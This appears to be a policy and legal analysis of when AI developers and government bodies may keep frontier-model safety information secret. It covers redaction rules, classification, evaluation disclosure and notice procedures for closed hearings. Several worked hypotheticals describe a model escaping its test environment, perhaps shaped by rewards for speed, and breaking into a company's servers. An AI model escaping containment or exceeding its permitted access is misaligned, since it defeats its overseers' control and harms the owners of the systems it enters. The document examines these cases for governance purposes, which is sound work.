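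A developer could make a better case by borrowing Sarepta's argument. Full test records might show rivals where a model is weak, which testing methods work and what the company plans to build next. That is a good reason to protect the records but a weak reason to hide the conclusion. The chemical law already separates effects from manufacturing methods, and an AI law could similarly make results public while protecting training methods and the details of how testers got the model to perform. Some detailed results would still need protection because they could help an attacker, but withholding them on those grounds is a security claim that needs its own evidence.

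### Who makes the redactions

California's SB 53 and the proposed federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) both let developers make the first redactions to the safety documents they must publish. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the federal bill in July 2026.

| | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act, section 4(f) (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
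| Limit on each cut | It must be necessary for one of these reasons | It must serve one of these reasons |
| Explanation to readers | The character of the cut and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The character of the cut and its justification |
| Original text | The developer keeps it for five years | The developer keeps it for at least five years |
| Unredacted copy | No duty to send one | Goes to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

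The bill's main improvement is that the government gets an unredacted copy. In California, an official who doubts a redaction has only the developer's description of it, unless an investigation obtains the original. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could compare the two versions and see if the developer had labeled something merely embarrassing, such as a failed test, a trade secret.

However, section 4 does not include a review process. The bill provides one only for the independent assessments that the largest developers would have to commission under section 5. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in those assessments that seemed too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Section 5 also limits redactions to what is "reasonably necessary." Congress could extend both provisions to section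 4.

The protection for "risk-prevention mechanisms" needs more care. Publishing exactly how a filter detects dangerous requests could help people evade it, which is a reason to protect those details. But a developer might cite the same protection to hide that the filter failed. The bill also doesn't define "trade secret", so people could argue over whether the broad definition in section 1839 or the narrower one from FOIA applies. The Under Secretary could address some of these problems through regulations, because the bill allows them to set standards for justifying redactions.

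### Four items from one incident

Suppose a model escapes its test environment, and a commission wants to publicly discuss the recipe the developer used to train the model, the model's overall score on a cyber test, the fact that a safeguard was switched off, and the date managers learned of the escape. The developer claims that all four are trade secrets.

The training recipe has the strongest claim. General techniques appear in published research, but the exact data mix and the order and settings of each training stage usually do not. If the developer limits access to a small team, a rival that learned the recipe could skip months of expensive experiments. The recipe should also meet FOIA's narrower definition, because it is a process for making a product. Representative Don Beyer, who is sponsoring a separate transparency bill, told Bloomberg Government that companies should not have to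 give away their "secret sauce," but that the public should get some insight into how they train and test models. If rewarding the model for completing tasks quickly contributed to the escape, the developer could follow that approach by disclosing this publicly without giving the settings. In a later lawsuit, a judge could let the other side's experts see the full recipe under a protective order.

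A summary score is much harder to protect. Anthropic described its model's cyber results to California legislators in public, and a company that regularly publishes such scores will struggle to show that it customarily keeps them private. Customers may also be able to get the score by running the same test on a released model. The claim is more plausible for an unreleased model, since a rival could learn from the score how far behind it was and change its own release plans. The advantage of secrecy fades at release, so the commission could delay publication until then if the public faces no danger in the meantime.

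The definitions differ most on the switched-off safeguard. The developer may have kept the fact secret, but a rival can't use it to build a better model, only to win over worried customers. Under Hrdy's argument, that kind of reputational harm would fall outside trade-secret law. The outcome under FOIA is less clear. The D.C. Circuit treats a product's unfavorable attributes as commercial information, and lost sales are a commercial harm, so an agency might be able to withhold a document that records the fact. The commission should still discuss it openly, because customers and other developers need to know whether the safeguard failed or was switched off. The witness can leave out how the safeguard works.

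The date managers learned of the escape is not a trade secret, because no competitor could profit from it. It also doesn't describe a sale or a product, so under the Ninth Circuit's reading it probably isn't commercial information. The date may determine whether the company met SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline. The FRONTIER Act would allow only 72 hours from when the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. The confidential report may be exempt from public-records requests, but the commission can ask a witness for the date in open session.

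## Weighing a security claim

Before granting a request to close a session on security grounds, an official should ask what someone could do with the information and when that danger will pass. Many requests leave both questions unanswered, because people use "national security" for four different claims: that the information is classified, that it describes an unfixed software flaw, that it would help someone build a weapon or misuse a model, or that it would reveal what the government can do or test.

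Classification is a legal status that only certain officials can confer. Other security claims are predictions of harm. A developer that calls its test results "national security information" still has to explain who could use them to cause harm, and how, unless an official has classified them.

| Claim | Who decides | What they must show | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is classified | An official with authority to classify | Describable damage to national security, in a listed category | On a date or event that the official sets, normally within 25 years |
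| It describes an unpatched flaw | The body holding the hearing, after asking the software's maker or a cyber agency | The flaw is real, users lack a fix, and the testimony would help an attacker | When most users have installed the fix |
| It would help someone build a weapon or misuse a model | The body holding the hearing, with expert advice | The testimony adds materially to what a capable person could already find | When the developer repairs the safeguard; for weapons knowledge, perhaps never |
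| It would reveal what the government can do or test | The agency concerned, usually by classifying the information | Which ability or weakness an adversary would learn about, and what the adversary could do with it | When the agency fixes the weakness or retires the method |

The row on classification describes existing rules. The others are mostly recommendations, because the law says little about dangerous information that nobody has classified.

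A single fact can support several of these claims. Citing the head of the NSA, Senator Warner told an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026, that an AI tool had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who gave a milder account. The official said that in joint tests with intelligence agencies, Anthropic's Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours, which does not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

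Neither account would have helped an attacker much, since neither named a system or a flaw. Those details should stay secret at least until the agencies have fixed the flaws. But finding a weakness is very different from breaking in, and the public could not tell which had happened. An agreed unclassified statement could have clarified this without adding to the danger.

### What classification requires

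*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set four conditions for classifying information. The person classifying it must have the authority to do so. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific matters related to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the classifier must determine that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

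Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure of the level must choose the lower one.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person, organization or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency that missed a dangerous ability when it tested a model can't classify the test report to conceal the mistake, or to protect the developer from bad publicity. This rule is weak because it depends on the official's motive. A report on a botched test may also describe a real vulnerability, and an official who wants to hide the mistake can truthfully cite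 the vulnerability as a reason to classify the report.

Someone planning a hearing can avoid part of that problem by asking for the document with its classification markings. Agencies must normally mark which portions are classified, who classified them and why. If only a small part is classified, they should put it in a separate addendum where practicable. A commission could then question witnesses in public about the unclassified paragraphs.

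Under Executive Order 13526, people with authorized access who think a classification is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and agencies must protect them from retaliation and let them appeal to an interagency panel. A commissioner with a security clearance could use this procedure. A journalist couldn't, but could ask the agency to review a particular document for declassification. In exceptional cases, an agency head may also release properly classified information because the public interest outweighs the damage. Nobody can enforce that balancing in court, because the order by its terms creates no reviewable rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that Congress passed a Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, evidently to further discourage officials from overclassifying.

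### Information that belongs to a developer

The ownership condition matters for AI because companies produce most of the evidence about their own models. If a developer tests its model on its own computers for its own purposes, officials ordinarily can't classify the results. They can if the NSA runs the test or pays the developer to run it. Under Obama's order, contractors, licensees and grant holders who create something they believe needs classification must also protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide.

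Joint testing makes it harder to separate classified information from what a company learned on its own. A company engineer may watch a model find a flaw in a government system, write her own notes, and then receive a classified analysis of the same event. Before she testifies, the agency should tell her which facts she may repeat. Otherwise she will probably refuse to discuss any of it, including things the company knew before the government was involved.

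Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts weapons design data from the moment it exists, and the government has argued that this covers data that private citizens work out on their own. It won a court order with that argument in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. If a model generated nuclear design data during a company's test, the government could make the same argument. Congress has not passed an equally broad rule for biological or cyber information.

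### Why courts defer

FOIA protects classified records only if they are "in fact properly classified," according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, and the Sunshine Act has a similar condition. A judge can therefore reject a classification, but judges usually accept it if the agency explains the expected damage in reasonable detail and nothing in the record contradicts the explanation.

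Judges have sensible reasons to defer on security claims. A judge doesn't know what a foreign intelligence service has already learned, the Constitution gives the President much of the responsibility for defense, and a wrongful disclosure can't be undone. But a judge who defers has decided only that the predicted harm from disclosure is plausible, which is a lower bar than finding the prediction correct.

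Deference also makes more sense for some parts of a security claim than for others. The NSA is better placed than any court to predict how a hostile government would use a list of vulnerable systems. It has no such advantage in determining whether a test is already public, whether a company has released a patch, or whether the developer described the same result at a conference. A judge or hearing officer can check facts like these, and should do so before deferring on the rest.

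### The mosaic argument

Agencies sometimes concede that a fact is harmless by itself but argue that an adversary could combine it with others. This argument is called the "mosaic" theory. In 2005, the legal scholar David Pozen described it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering that items of little use separately can become valuable when combined, because the combination shows how they are related (definition reproduced in FreeGovInfo, *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*).

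The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about a request for the names of researchers and institutions in MKULTRA, the agency's secret program of experiments on controlling human behavior. The Court let the CIA withhold even the names of some institutions, because a knowledgeable observer might use them to identify the researchers. It endorsed a line that courts have repeated ever since: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broader view. Emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes a later D.C. Circuit opinion that repeats the line.

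Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact but disputed when used as an argument. Pozen also thought it essentially valid, but objected that agencies had applied it in unfalsifiable ways. If any detail might complete a picture that only the adversary can see, an agency can treat every detail as unsafe to release without ever saying what the picture would show.

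Courts disagreed about the argument in post-9/11 cases over closed deportation hearings. Judge Becker accepted it in the Third Circuit's *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002), while the Sixth Circuit thought it would justify closing any hearing, even a criminal trial. Regis Fernandez, a lawyer who represented almost 100 people whom the government had labeled "special interest," told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the government later removed the label from about two-thirds of them. Investigators may have cleared some of these people only because the hearings had stayed secret, but his experience suggests that the government's blanket closure order overreached, since the label evidently covered many cases that didn't need it for long.

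Executive Order 13526 contains a stricter version of the mosaic theory that would work well for AI hearings. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if the combination reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. Anyone who makes a mosaic claim about a hearing could meet a similar test by listing the pieces and explaining, in private if necessary, what they show together.

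Suppose a witness plans to name a brand of hospital software, the type of flaw a model found in it, and where in the program the flaw is. With all three facts, a skilled attacker might find the flaw within hours. Leaving out the brand would probably prevent this, and the rest of the testimony could go ahead in public. A mosaic claim is often a better argument for withholding one fact than for closing the session.

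The best reason for caution is that officials can't be sure they know every piece of information an adversary already has. This reason is stronger when the adversary is a foreign intelligence service that collects such pieces for years, and when the subject is the government's own methods. It is weaker when the information is a summary score.

### Sorting the contents of an evaluation

The parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation carry very different risks, though developers and agencies sometimes treat the whole evaluation as one sensitive document. The threshold is the level of ability that triggers a review or extra safeguards. The overall result is how well the model did. The method covers the kind of tasks, the number of attempts, and the tools and instructions the testers gave the model. The test questions are the tasks themselves. The outputs are what the model produced, which could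 include a working exploit or instructions for making a pathogen.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI have published evaluations of named models, so there is a good deal of evidence about which parts of an evaluation officials consider safe to release.

CAISI and AISI publish overall results in considerable detail. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with several American models. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the available milestones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%, and GLM-5.2 reached 21.4%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Both institutes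 published Mythos Preview's scores even though Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability.

Officials have also described methods in outline. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The assessment adds that the simulated network has no active defenders and that the test doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that these models could break into a well-defended company, which the test doesn't show.

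AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish its methods in full. It probably has most reason to protect its techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, since an attacker could use them too.

The institutes are more guarded about test questions. ExploitBench is public, but it uses 41 flaws that already have patches. CAISI keeps private a set of 30 malicious cyber requests that it uses to test safeguards, and describes them only by general type. It discloses even less about its biology questions, giving neither their number nor their topics, but it still reports that GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. It scores how much relevant detail each answer contained, so readers learn how much detail a model gave without seeing the answers.

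A second reason to keep test questions private is that a developer who knows them can train its model on them, and the test then no longer measures general ability. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, the model did worse on some tests missing from its developer's report, including one whose questions CAISI had held back. The developer may have reported only the tests its model was best at. Either way, private questions give outsiders a reason to trust the published score. An official who withholds questions to protect a test should give that as the reason, rather than citing security.

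| Part of the evaluation | What officials have released | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Compute thresholds in laws; no capability threshold from the federal review | Public |
| Overall result | Exact scores and comparisons for named models | Public, after a short delay if needed |
| Method | Outlines, with stated limits | Public in outline, with performance-boosting techniques closed |
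| Test questions | Public benchmarks only | Closed, unless already public or harmless |
| Model outputs | Summaries and scores | Closed until the danger has passed |

A developer that wants to hide a summary score on security grounds therefore has to explain why its score would be more dangerous to release than those already published. It might be able to, because officials chose which results to release. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* acknowledges that many results stay private because they contain sensitive material, and these may include the most alarming ones. The published evidence also covers cyber tests more fully than biological ones.

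Politics may also affect the choice. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) questioned a reported halt to CAISI's publications. CAISI's July 2026 reports then focused on Chinese models and included American models mainly as stronger models for comparison.

Some of what the institutes released could help an attacker a little. CAISI disclosed that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit in ten test tasks, and a criminal could learn from this that the model is worth trying. CAISI also noted that users can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so keeping the finding secret would have protected very little. If the same weakness appeared in a model that only its developer could modify, officials should tell the developer first and the public once the developer has fixed it.

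The benefits of publication are easier to see. AISI's report on Mythos Preview advised organizations to install security updates promptly and tighten access to their systems. Published scores also let outsiders check a company's claims about its own model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Outsiders can also notice small discrepancies between published scores and ask about them. CAISI's report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment a few weeks later gives it 24%, possibly because the test setup changed.

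### Public thresholds and secret tests

The federal review that began in 2026 keeps more secret than these institutes have. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all such models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

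De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release and that some technical details should be classified. But she argues that officials should publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, what standard of evidence applies, and how the NSA director reaches a decision. Developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the review will cover it.

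She cites export control as a precedent. For decades, she writes, the government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels above which companies faced restrictions, but kept its methods of assessing the technology classified. Companies could work out their obligations without seeing classified information.

The comparison is useful but imperfect. A company knows the key length of its own product, and anyone can measure a processor's speed, but a model's measured hacking ability depends on the test and on how skillfully someone runs it. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing from a published figure of "60% on the classified benchmark." Training compute is easier to measure in advance, but De Mooy warns that later fine-tuning can change what a model can do without crossing a compute threshold. She therefore treats any published number as a first screen,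 which officials would combine with capability tests and update as the technology changes.

One workable version would describe the threshold in words, such as the ability to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network without human help, and give an approximate score on a public test. The classified tests would still decide borderline cases. One drawback is that a developer might train its model to score just below the public threshold, but the classified tests exist partly to catch that. The executive order may already permit this arrangement, since it calls for a classified benchmarking process but doesn't expressly require the threshold to be secret too.

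Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to find errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. This would improve the tests without publishing them. It wouldn't tell developers or the public what the standard is, so it complements De Mooy's proposal but can't replace it.

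A column in Semafor is less critical of the secrecy. It concedes that secret approval methods for medicines or cars would not inspire confidence, but argues that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so officials have little to hide. On this view, the practical value of the review is that the government learns early what new models can do in cyber offense and defense, which it would want to keep private.

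Getting a head start is a good reason to keep particular findings secret for a while. If the NSA learns that a new model can defeat a common type of security software, it can warn defenders before criminals get the same ability. It may also want to use the ability against foreign targets. Neither requires hiding the threshold. De Mooy would classify technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

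The advantage may also be short-lived. In AISI's tests in the spring, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By August, Kimi K3 had completed it once in ten attempts, according to the UK AISI and CAISI assessment. If rivals can match a secret capability within about four months, the reason for keeping it secret may last only about that long.

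The government's interest in offense creates a further difficulty, because a flaw is useful for spying only until someone fixes it. The United States handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. The White House published the process's charter and criteria in 2017 but keeps most individual decisions secret. Publishing the rules while keeping most individual decisions secret would also suit AI reviews.

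### Secrecy that ends on a date or event

Security researchers have long dealt with information that is useful to the public but dangerous to release right away. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero team, for instance, normally allows 90 days. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

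The deadline protects the public from an attacker who reads the report too early. It also pressures the maker to fix the flaw, because leaving it unfixed can't postpone publication forever. A commission holding a closed session on AI could do the same by stating at the outset what event will end the secrecy and setting a final date in case that event never happens.

The commission should wait until most users have installed the patch, not just until its release, because a patch shows attackers what the maker changed. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an attack when given a vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it. Mythos Preview's high score suggests that the days just after a patch comes out may be especially dangerous for anyone slow to install it. The cybersecurity clearinghouse that the White House ordered in June could help the commission judge when enough users have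 installed the patch, since its job includes validating flaws and coordinating the distribution of patches.

Gaps in a model's safeguards need a different trigger for publication. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far disclosure methods from computer security can help with these gaps. A developer can retrain a model or add a filter, but the fix may block one way of phrasing a dangerous request and miss others. An outside retest that confirms the fix works is therefore a better trigger than the developer's announcement that it has solved the problem.

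Instructions for making a pathogen will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now, because no fix can make them safe to release. Executive Order 13526 similarly exempts key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from its normal time limits on classification. Even in these cases, the government should withhold only the instructions. The public can still know that a model produced them, how often, and whether the developer has since prevented it.

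For most other information, the order requires officials who classify information to choose a date or event for declassification, and sets a default of ten years if they can't determine an earlier one. Ten years is far too long for most facts about a model that its developer will replace within months. In the hospital case, a commission might keep its session on the exploit closed until 30 days after the software's maker releases a patch, but for no more than six months. If the flaw were still dangerous then, the commission could extend the secrecy, but it would have to find out why hospitals remained unprotected.

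## Giving notice, recording the decision and answering a challenge

A federal body that wants to close a session on frontier AI usually has to announce the session a week ahead. Commissions and advisory committees must also explain the closure in writing, while congressional committees can decide to close a hearing on the day it takes place. An outsider who objects can sue a commission under the Sunshine Act, but is much more likely to obtain a transcript than to get the commission's decision overturned.

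### Commissions

Under section 552b of the U.S. Code, a Sunshine Act agency has to take five steps to close a session:

1. Vote. A majority of the agency's entire membership must agree, so a five-member commission needs three votes even if only three members attend. The agency records each vote, and members can't vote by proxy.
2. Announce the meeting. At least a week ahead, the agency must publish the time, place and subject, whether the meeting is open or closed, and the name and phone number of an official who can answer questions. It must then send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
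3. Explain. Within one day of the vote, the agency must publish how each member voted, a full written explanation, and a list of everyone it expects to attend, with their affiliations.
4. Certify. The agency's chief lawyer must publicly certify that, in his or her opinion, the agency may close the meeting, and must name each exemption that applies.
5. Record. The agency must keep a complete transcript or recording. Minutes are enough only if it closed the meeting to protect bank reports or market-sensitive information, or to discuss litigation and formal cases. A session closed for trade secrets needs the full record.

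According to the U.S. Code's *Open meetings*, Congress last amended the section in 1995 and changed only the provision on annual reports, so these periods date from 1976.

For a reporter, the list of attendees may be the most useful of these documents. A notice might describe the subject as "a software vulnerability," but a list with four engineers from one AI developer shows whose model is involved. The agency can leave exempt information, such as the name of an engineer who reported a problem in confidence, out of the list or the explanation, but the members have to vote on that too. The lawyer's certificate is a weaker safeguard because the lawyer works for the agency and gives only an opinion, but it does make a named person responsible for the legal ground.

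An agency that may properly close most of its meetings to protect commercial information, bank reports or market-sensitive information, or to discuss litigation and formal cases, can adopt a regulation that lets members vote to close each meeting as it starts. The agency then needs to announce the meeting only "at the earliest practicable time," and it doesn't have to publish an explanation or a list of attendees. It must still produce the certificate and the recording. An AI commission that spent most of its time on developers' confidential submissions might qualify, and the public would then lose its week's notice. Legislators could prevent this by barring the commission from using the procedure.

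### Advisory committees

FACA requires only "timely" notice, and a regulation sets the number of days. The current Code of Federal Regulations requires an advisory committee to publish its notice in the Federal Register at least 7 calendar days before a meeting. The Code's *How are advisory committee meetings announced to the public?* (2024) set the period at 15 days, and older guides still give that figure.

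In December 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) cut the advisory-committee notice period by more than half, in a rewrite of its rules on subjects from government aircraft to mail. The rewrite, *Federal Management Regulation* (2025), took effect the day GSA published it. GSA did not ask for public comment first, relying on an exemption for agency management and public property. In the summary, GSA says that it streamlined the advisory-committee rules and increased accountability, but gives no reason for shortening the notice period.

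Some agencies set longer notice periods. In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission's rule for its advisory committees still required 15 days' notice, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of meetings*. An official planning a meeting should therefore check the agency's rule as well as GSA's.

To close a FACA meeting, the federal officer assigned to the committee asks the agency head for permission, citing a Sunshine Act exemption. The agency head, who is often the person the committee advises, decides without a vote. The decision must come before the agency publishes the meeting notice, because the notice has to state the reasons for closure. Anyone can request a copy of the written decision.

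Closing a meeting ends the public's right to attend and take part, but section 1009 of the U.S. Code still requires notice and record-keeping. The minutes must list who attended, describe each matter discussed and attach any reports the committee received. The chair has 90 days to certify them. Minutes are less informative than a transcript, since whoever writes them chooses what to include.

The regulation also excludes some gatherings from the notice rules. Two or more members may meet privately to gather information or analyze facts before a public meeting, as long as they don't deliberate. They could watch a model break into a test network without giving public notice, and the public would see only the later discussion. The exclusion is reasonable for reading and research, but members may find it hard not to talk about a demonstration they have just seen.

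### Congressional committees

Congressional committees must give the same week's notice, but the notice can contain less. A House chair must announce the date, place and subject of a hearing online and in the Congressional Record, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same one-week period applies to Senate committees other than Appropriations and Budget, according to the service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Neither rule requires the notice to say that a closure is planned.

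Members vote in open session on whether to close a meeting, so a reporter may learn of the closure only minutes before having to leave. Under the U.S. Senate rule, a committee can first go into closed session to discuss whether it has grounds for closure, but must then return to open session for a recorded vote.

House witnesses' written statements can give an earlier clue. The committee is supposed to publish them at least 24 hours before the witness appears, where practicable, with redactions to protect the witness's privacy and security. Staff who read an engineer's statement in advance can also spot dangerous details early enough to plan to close only a short part of the hearing instead of the whole afternoon.

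A Senate committee must keep a complete transcript or recording of every meeting, open or closed, unless a majority of its members vote otherwise, according to the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging Rules of Procedure*. A commission under the Sunshine Act cannot vote to waive its record-keeping requirement.

### A calendar for October 15, 2026

A commission, advisory committee or congressional committee that plans a closed session for Thursday, October 15, 2026, ordinarily has to give notice by October 8. An FTC advisory committee would have to publish its notice by September 30 if the FTC's 15-day rule still applied.

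| Date | Commission under the Sunshine Act | Advisory committee under FACA |
|---|---|---|
| October 7 or earlier | Members vote on closure | Agency head signs the written determination |
| October 8 | Last day to announce the meeting | Last day for the notice to appear in the Federal Register |
| One day after the vote | Votes, explanation and list of attendees due | No equivalent |
| October 15 | The commission makes a transcript or recording | The committee keeps minutes |
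| November 14 | Last day for another closed meeting on the same matter under the same vote | No equivalent |
| December 14 | Last day to sue, if the commission gave proper notice | No deadline in FACA's meeting rules |
| January 13, 2027 | No equivalent | Last day for the chair to certify the minutes |
| October 15, 2028 | Earliest date on which the commission may discard the transcript | No equivalent |

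A commission meets its October 8 deadline by making the announcement, which the Federal Register can print later. An advisory committee's notice must be in print by October 8, so staff have to submit it earlier. The 2028 date becomes later if the session concerned a case that was still running, because the commission must keep the transcript for at least a year after the case ends.

The deadline for suing is later if the commission did not give proper notice of a meeting. If it held an unannounced meeting on October 15 and admitted this on December 1, the 60 days would run from the admission, and a journalist could sue until about the end of January 2027.

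### When there is no time for a week's notice

Suppose a software company tells the commission on Tuesday, October 13, that attackers have begun using a flaw that an AI model found in its hospital software. To meet that Thursday, without the usual week's notice, a majority of the members must decide by recorded vote that the agency's business requires the earlier date. They must then announce the meeting as soon as practicable. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other disasters, had the same one-week rule and recorded-vote exception in July 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for public announcement of meetings*. These rules evidently don't stop an agency from responding to emergencies.

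The exception shortens only the notice period. The commission would still need a separate vote to close the session, a written explanation by the next day, the lawyer's certificate and a recording.

An advisory committee can give less than seven days' notice if the agency head finds "exceptional circumstances," or if the President finds it necessary for national security. The notice must include the reasons. The 2024 regulation gave a national emergency and a natural disaster as examples of exceptional circumstances. GSA removed both examples in 2025, returning the wording to roughly that of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). Under any of these versions, an attack in progress should qualify and a developer's wish to release its model next week should not, but without the examples, someone objecting to short notice for the release has less to cite.

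In Congress, a House committee can waive the week's notice by a vote, or its chair can waive it if the committee's senior minority member agrees that there is good cause. A Senate committee can also shorten the notice period for good cause. Requiring the senior minority member's agreement gives the minority in the House some control over when urgency can justify shorter notice, but the majority can avoid that requirement by calling a vote.

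A commission may also want to close a session it has already announced as open. For example, a witness's lawyer might warn on October 14 that the witness's answers will reveal how to exploit the flaw. The commission could then close the session only if a majority of its entire membership found, by recorded vote, that agency business required the change and that the commission could not have announced it earlier. The second finding would be hard to make honestly if nobody had asked the witness what she planned to say. The commission can avoid this problem by requesting outlines of testimony before October 8.

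### What a useful closure notice contains

A commission that wants to reveal as little as possible might publish this:

> The Commission will hold a closed meeting at 10 a.m. on October 15 to consider matters exempt under 5 U.S.C. 552b(c)(4).

The reader learns that the session involves business information, but not whose it is, why it is sensitive, or whether the whole day is closed. Without those details, nobody could write a sensible objection to the closure. The notice also lacks a place, a contact and a fuller description of the subject. It would probably fall short of the "full written explanation" that the Sunshine Act also requires.

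A more useful version would be only a few sentences longer:

> On October 15 the Commission will meet at its headquarters to hear evidence about a flaw that an AI model found in software used by hospitals. The meeting will be open to the public from 10 a.m. to noon and closed from noon to 12:45, while the software's maker explains how the flaw works. The maker gave the Commission these details in confidence, and users do not yet have a fix (exemption 4). Members voted 4 to 1 to close this part. The Secretary, Maria Lopez (202-555-0142), will answer questions and take objections until October 13. The Commission will review the transcript for release 30 days after a fix is available.

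An objector can now dispute specific points. A security researcher might know that someone published the flaw last month, or that a fix already exists. A hospital might say it needs to hear the closed part to protect its patients. The notice doesn't help an attacker much, because it names neither the software nor the type of flaw. If "software used by hospitals" were too revealing, the members could vote to leave out the word "hospitals."

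The exemption for planned actions lapses once the plan is public, so a commission that closes a session under it could lose the exemption by explaining that it is about to order a repair. The commission should describe the harm from early disclosure in general terms and put the details of the planned order in a document it keeps for a judge.

### Who else should hear about it

The Sunshine Act and FACA require notice to the public at large, but neither makes an agency contact the people with the most at stake. GSA's regulation says only that agencies "should" also use websites, social media and other methods suited to the committee's audience. Good practice for AI hearings would go further for three groups.

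Officials should notify the developer before the public, because they need to receive any secrecy claims before they vote and publish their reasons. Notifying the developer two weeks before the public notice would usually give it enough time to mark the passages it wants protected and explain why. Officials should tell the developer that they will publish its explanation, since companies tend to make narrower claims when outsiders will read them.

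The victims of an incident may want openness, secrecy or both. A company whose servers an escaped model broke into might want the public to know what the developer did wrong, but also want to hide the weakness that let the model in. If the notice or the list of attendees would identify a victim who has not spoken publicly, officials should warn that person or company first. The Sunshine Act lets people directly affected ask for the meeting to be closed to protect their privacy, but they can do so only if they know about it.

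The act has no matching procedure for people who want a session open. Reporters can write to the agency, but the act does not require the members to consider the letter or vote on it. An agency could correct this imbalance with little effort by emailing the notice to reporters who have asked for it, setting a deadline for objections, and letting objectors speak for a few minutes at the start of the session, before it is closed to the public. The members might learn something from the objections, and answering them in advance will make the closure easier to defend in court.

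The main drawback is delay, because an agency facing an active attack can't wait for three rounds of letters. Advance word to a developer could also leak or give the developer time to prepare its employees' answers. Officials can limit such preparation by telling the developer the subject of the session but not the questions.

### Suing a commission

Any person may sue under the Sunshine Act, including a journalist, a rival company or a citizen with no other connection to the case, but the act covers only certain agencies. In *Rushforth v. Council of Economic Advisers* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held that the plaintiff had standing to sue but that the council was not an agency covered by the act.

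A plaintiff challenging a closed meeting can sue where the agency held it, where the agency has its headquarters, or in Washington, D.C. The agency then has to justify the closure, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove what happened in the meeting. The judge may read the transcript privately (*in camera*) and decide which parts of the meeting the agency should have left open.

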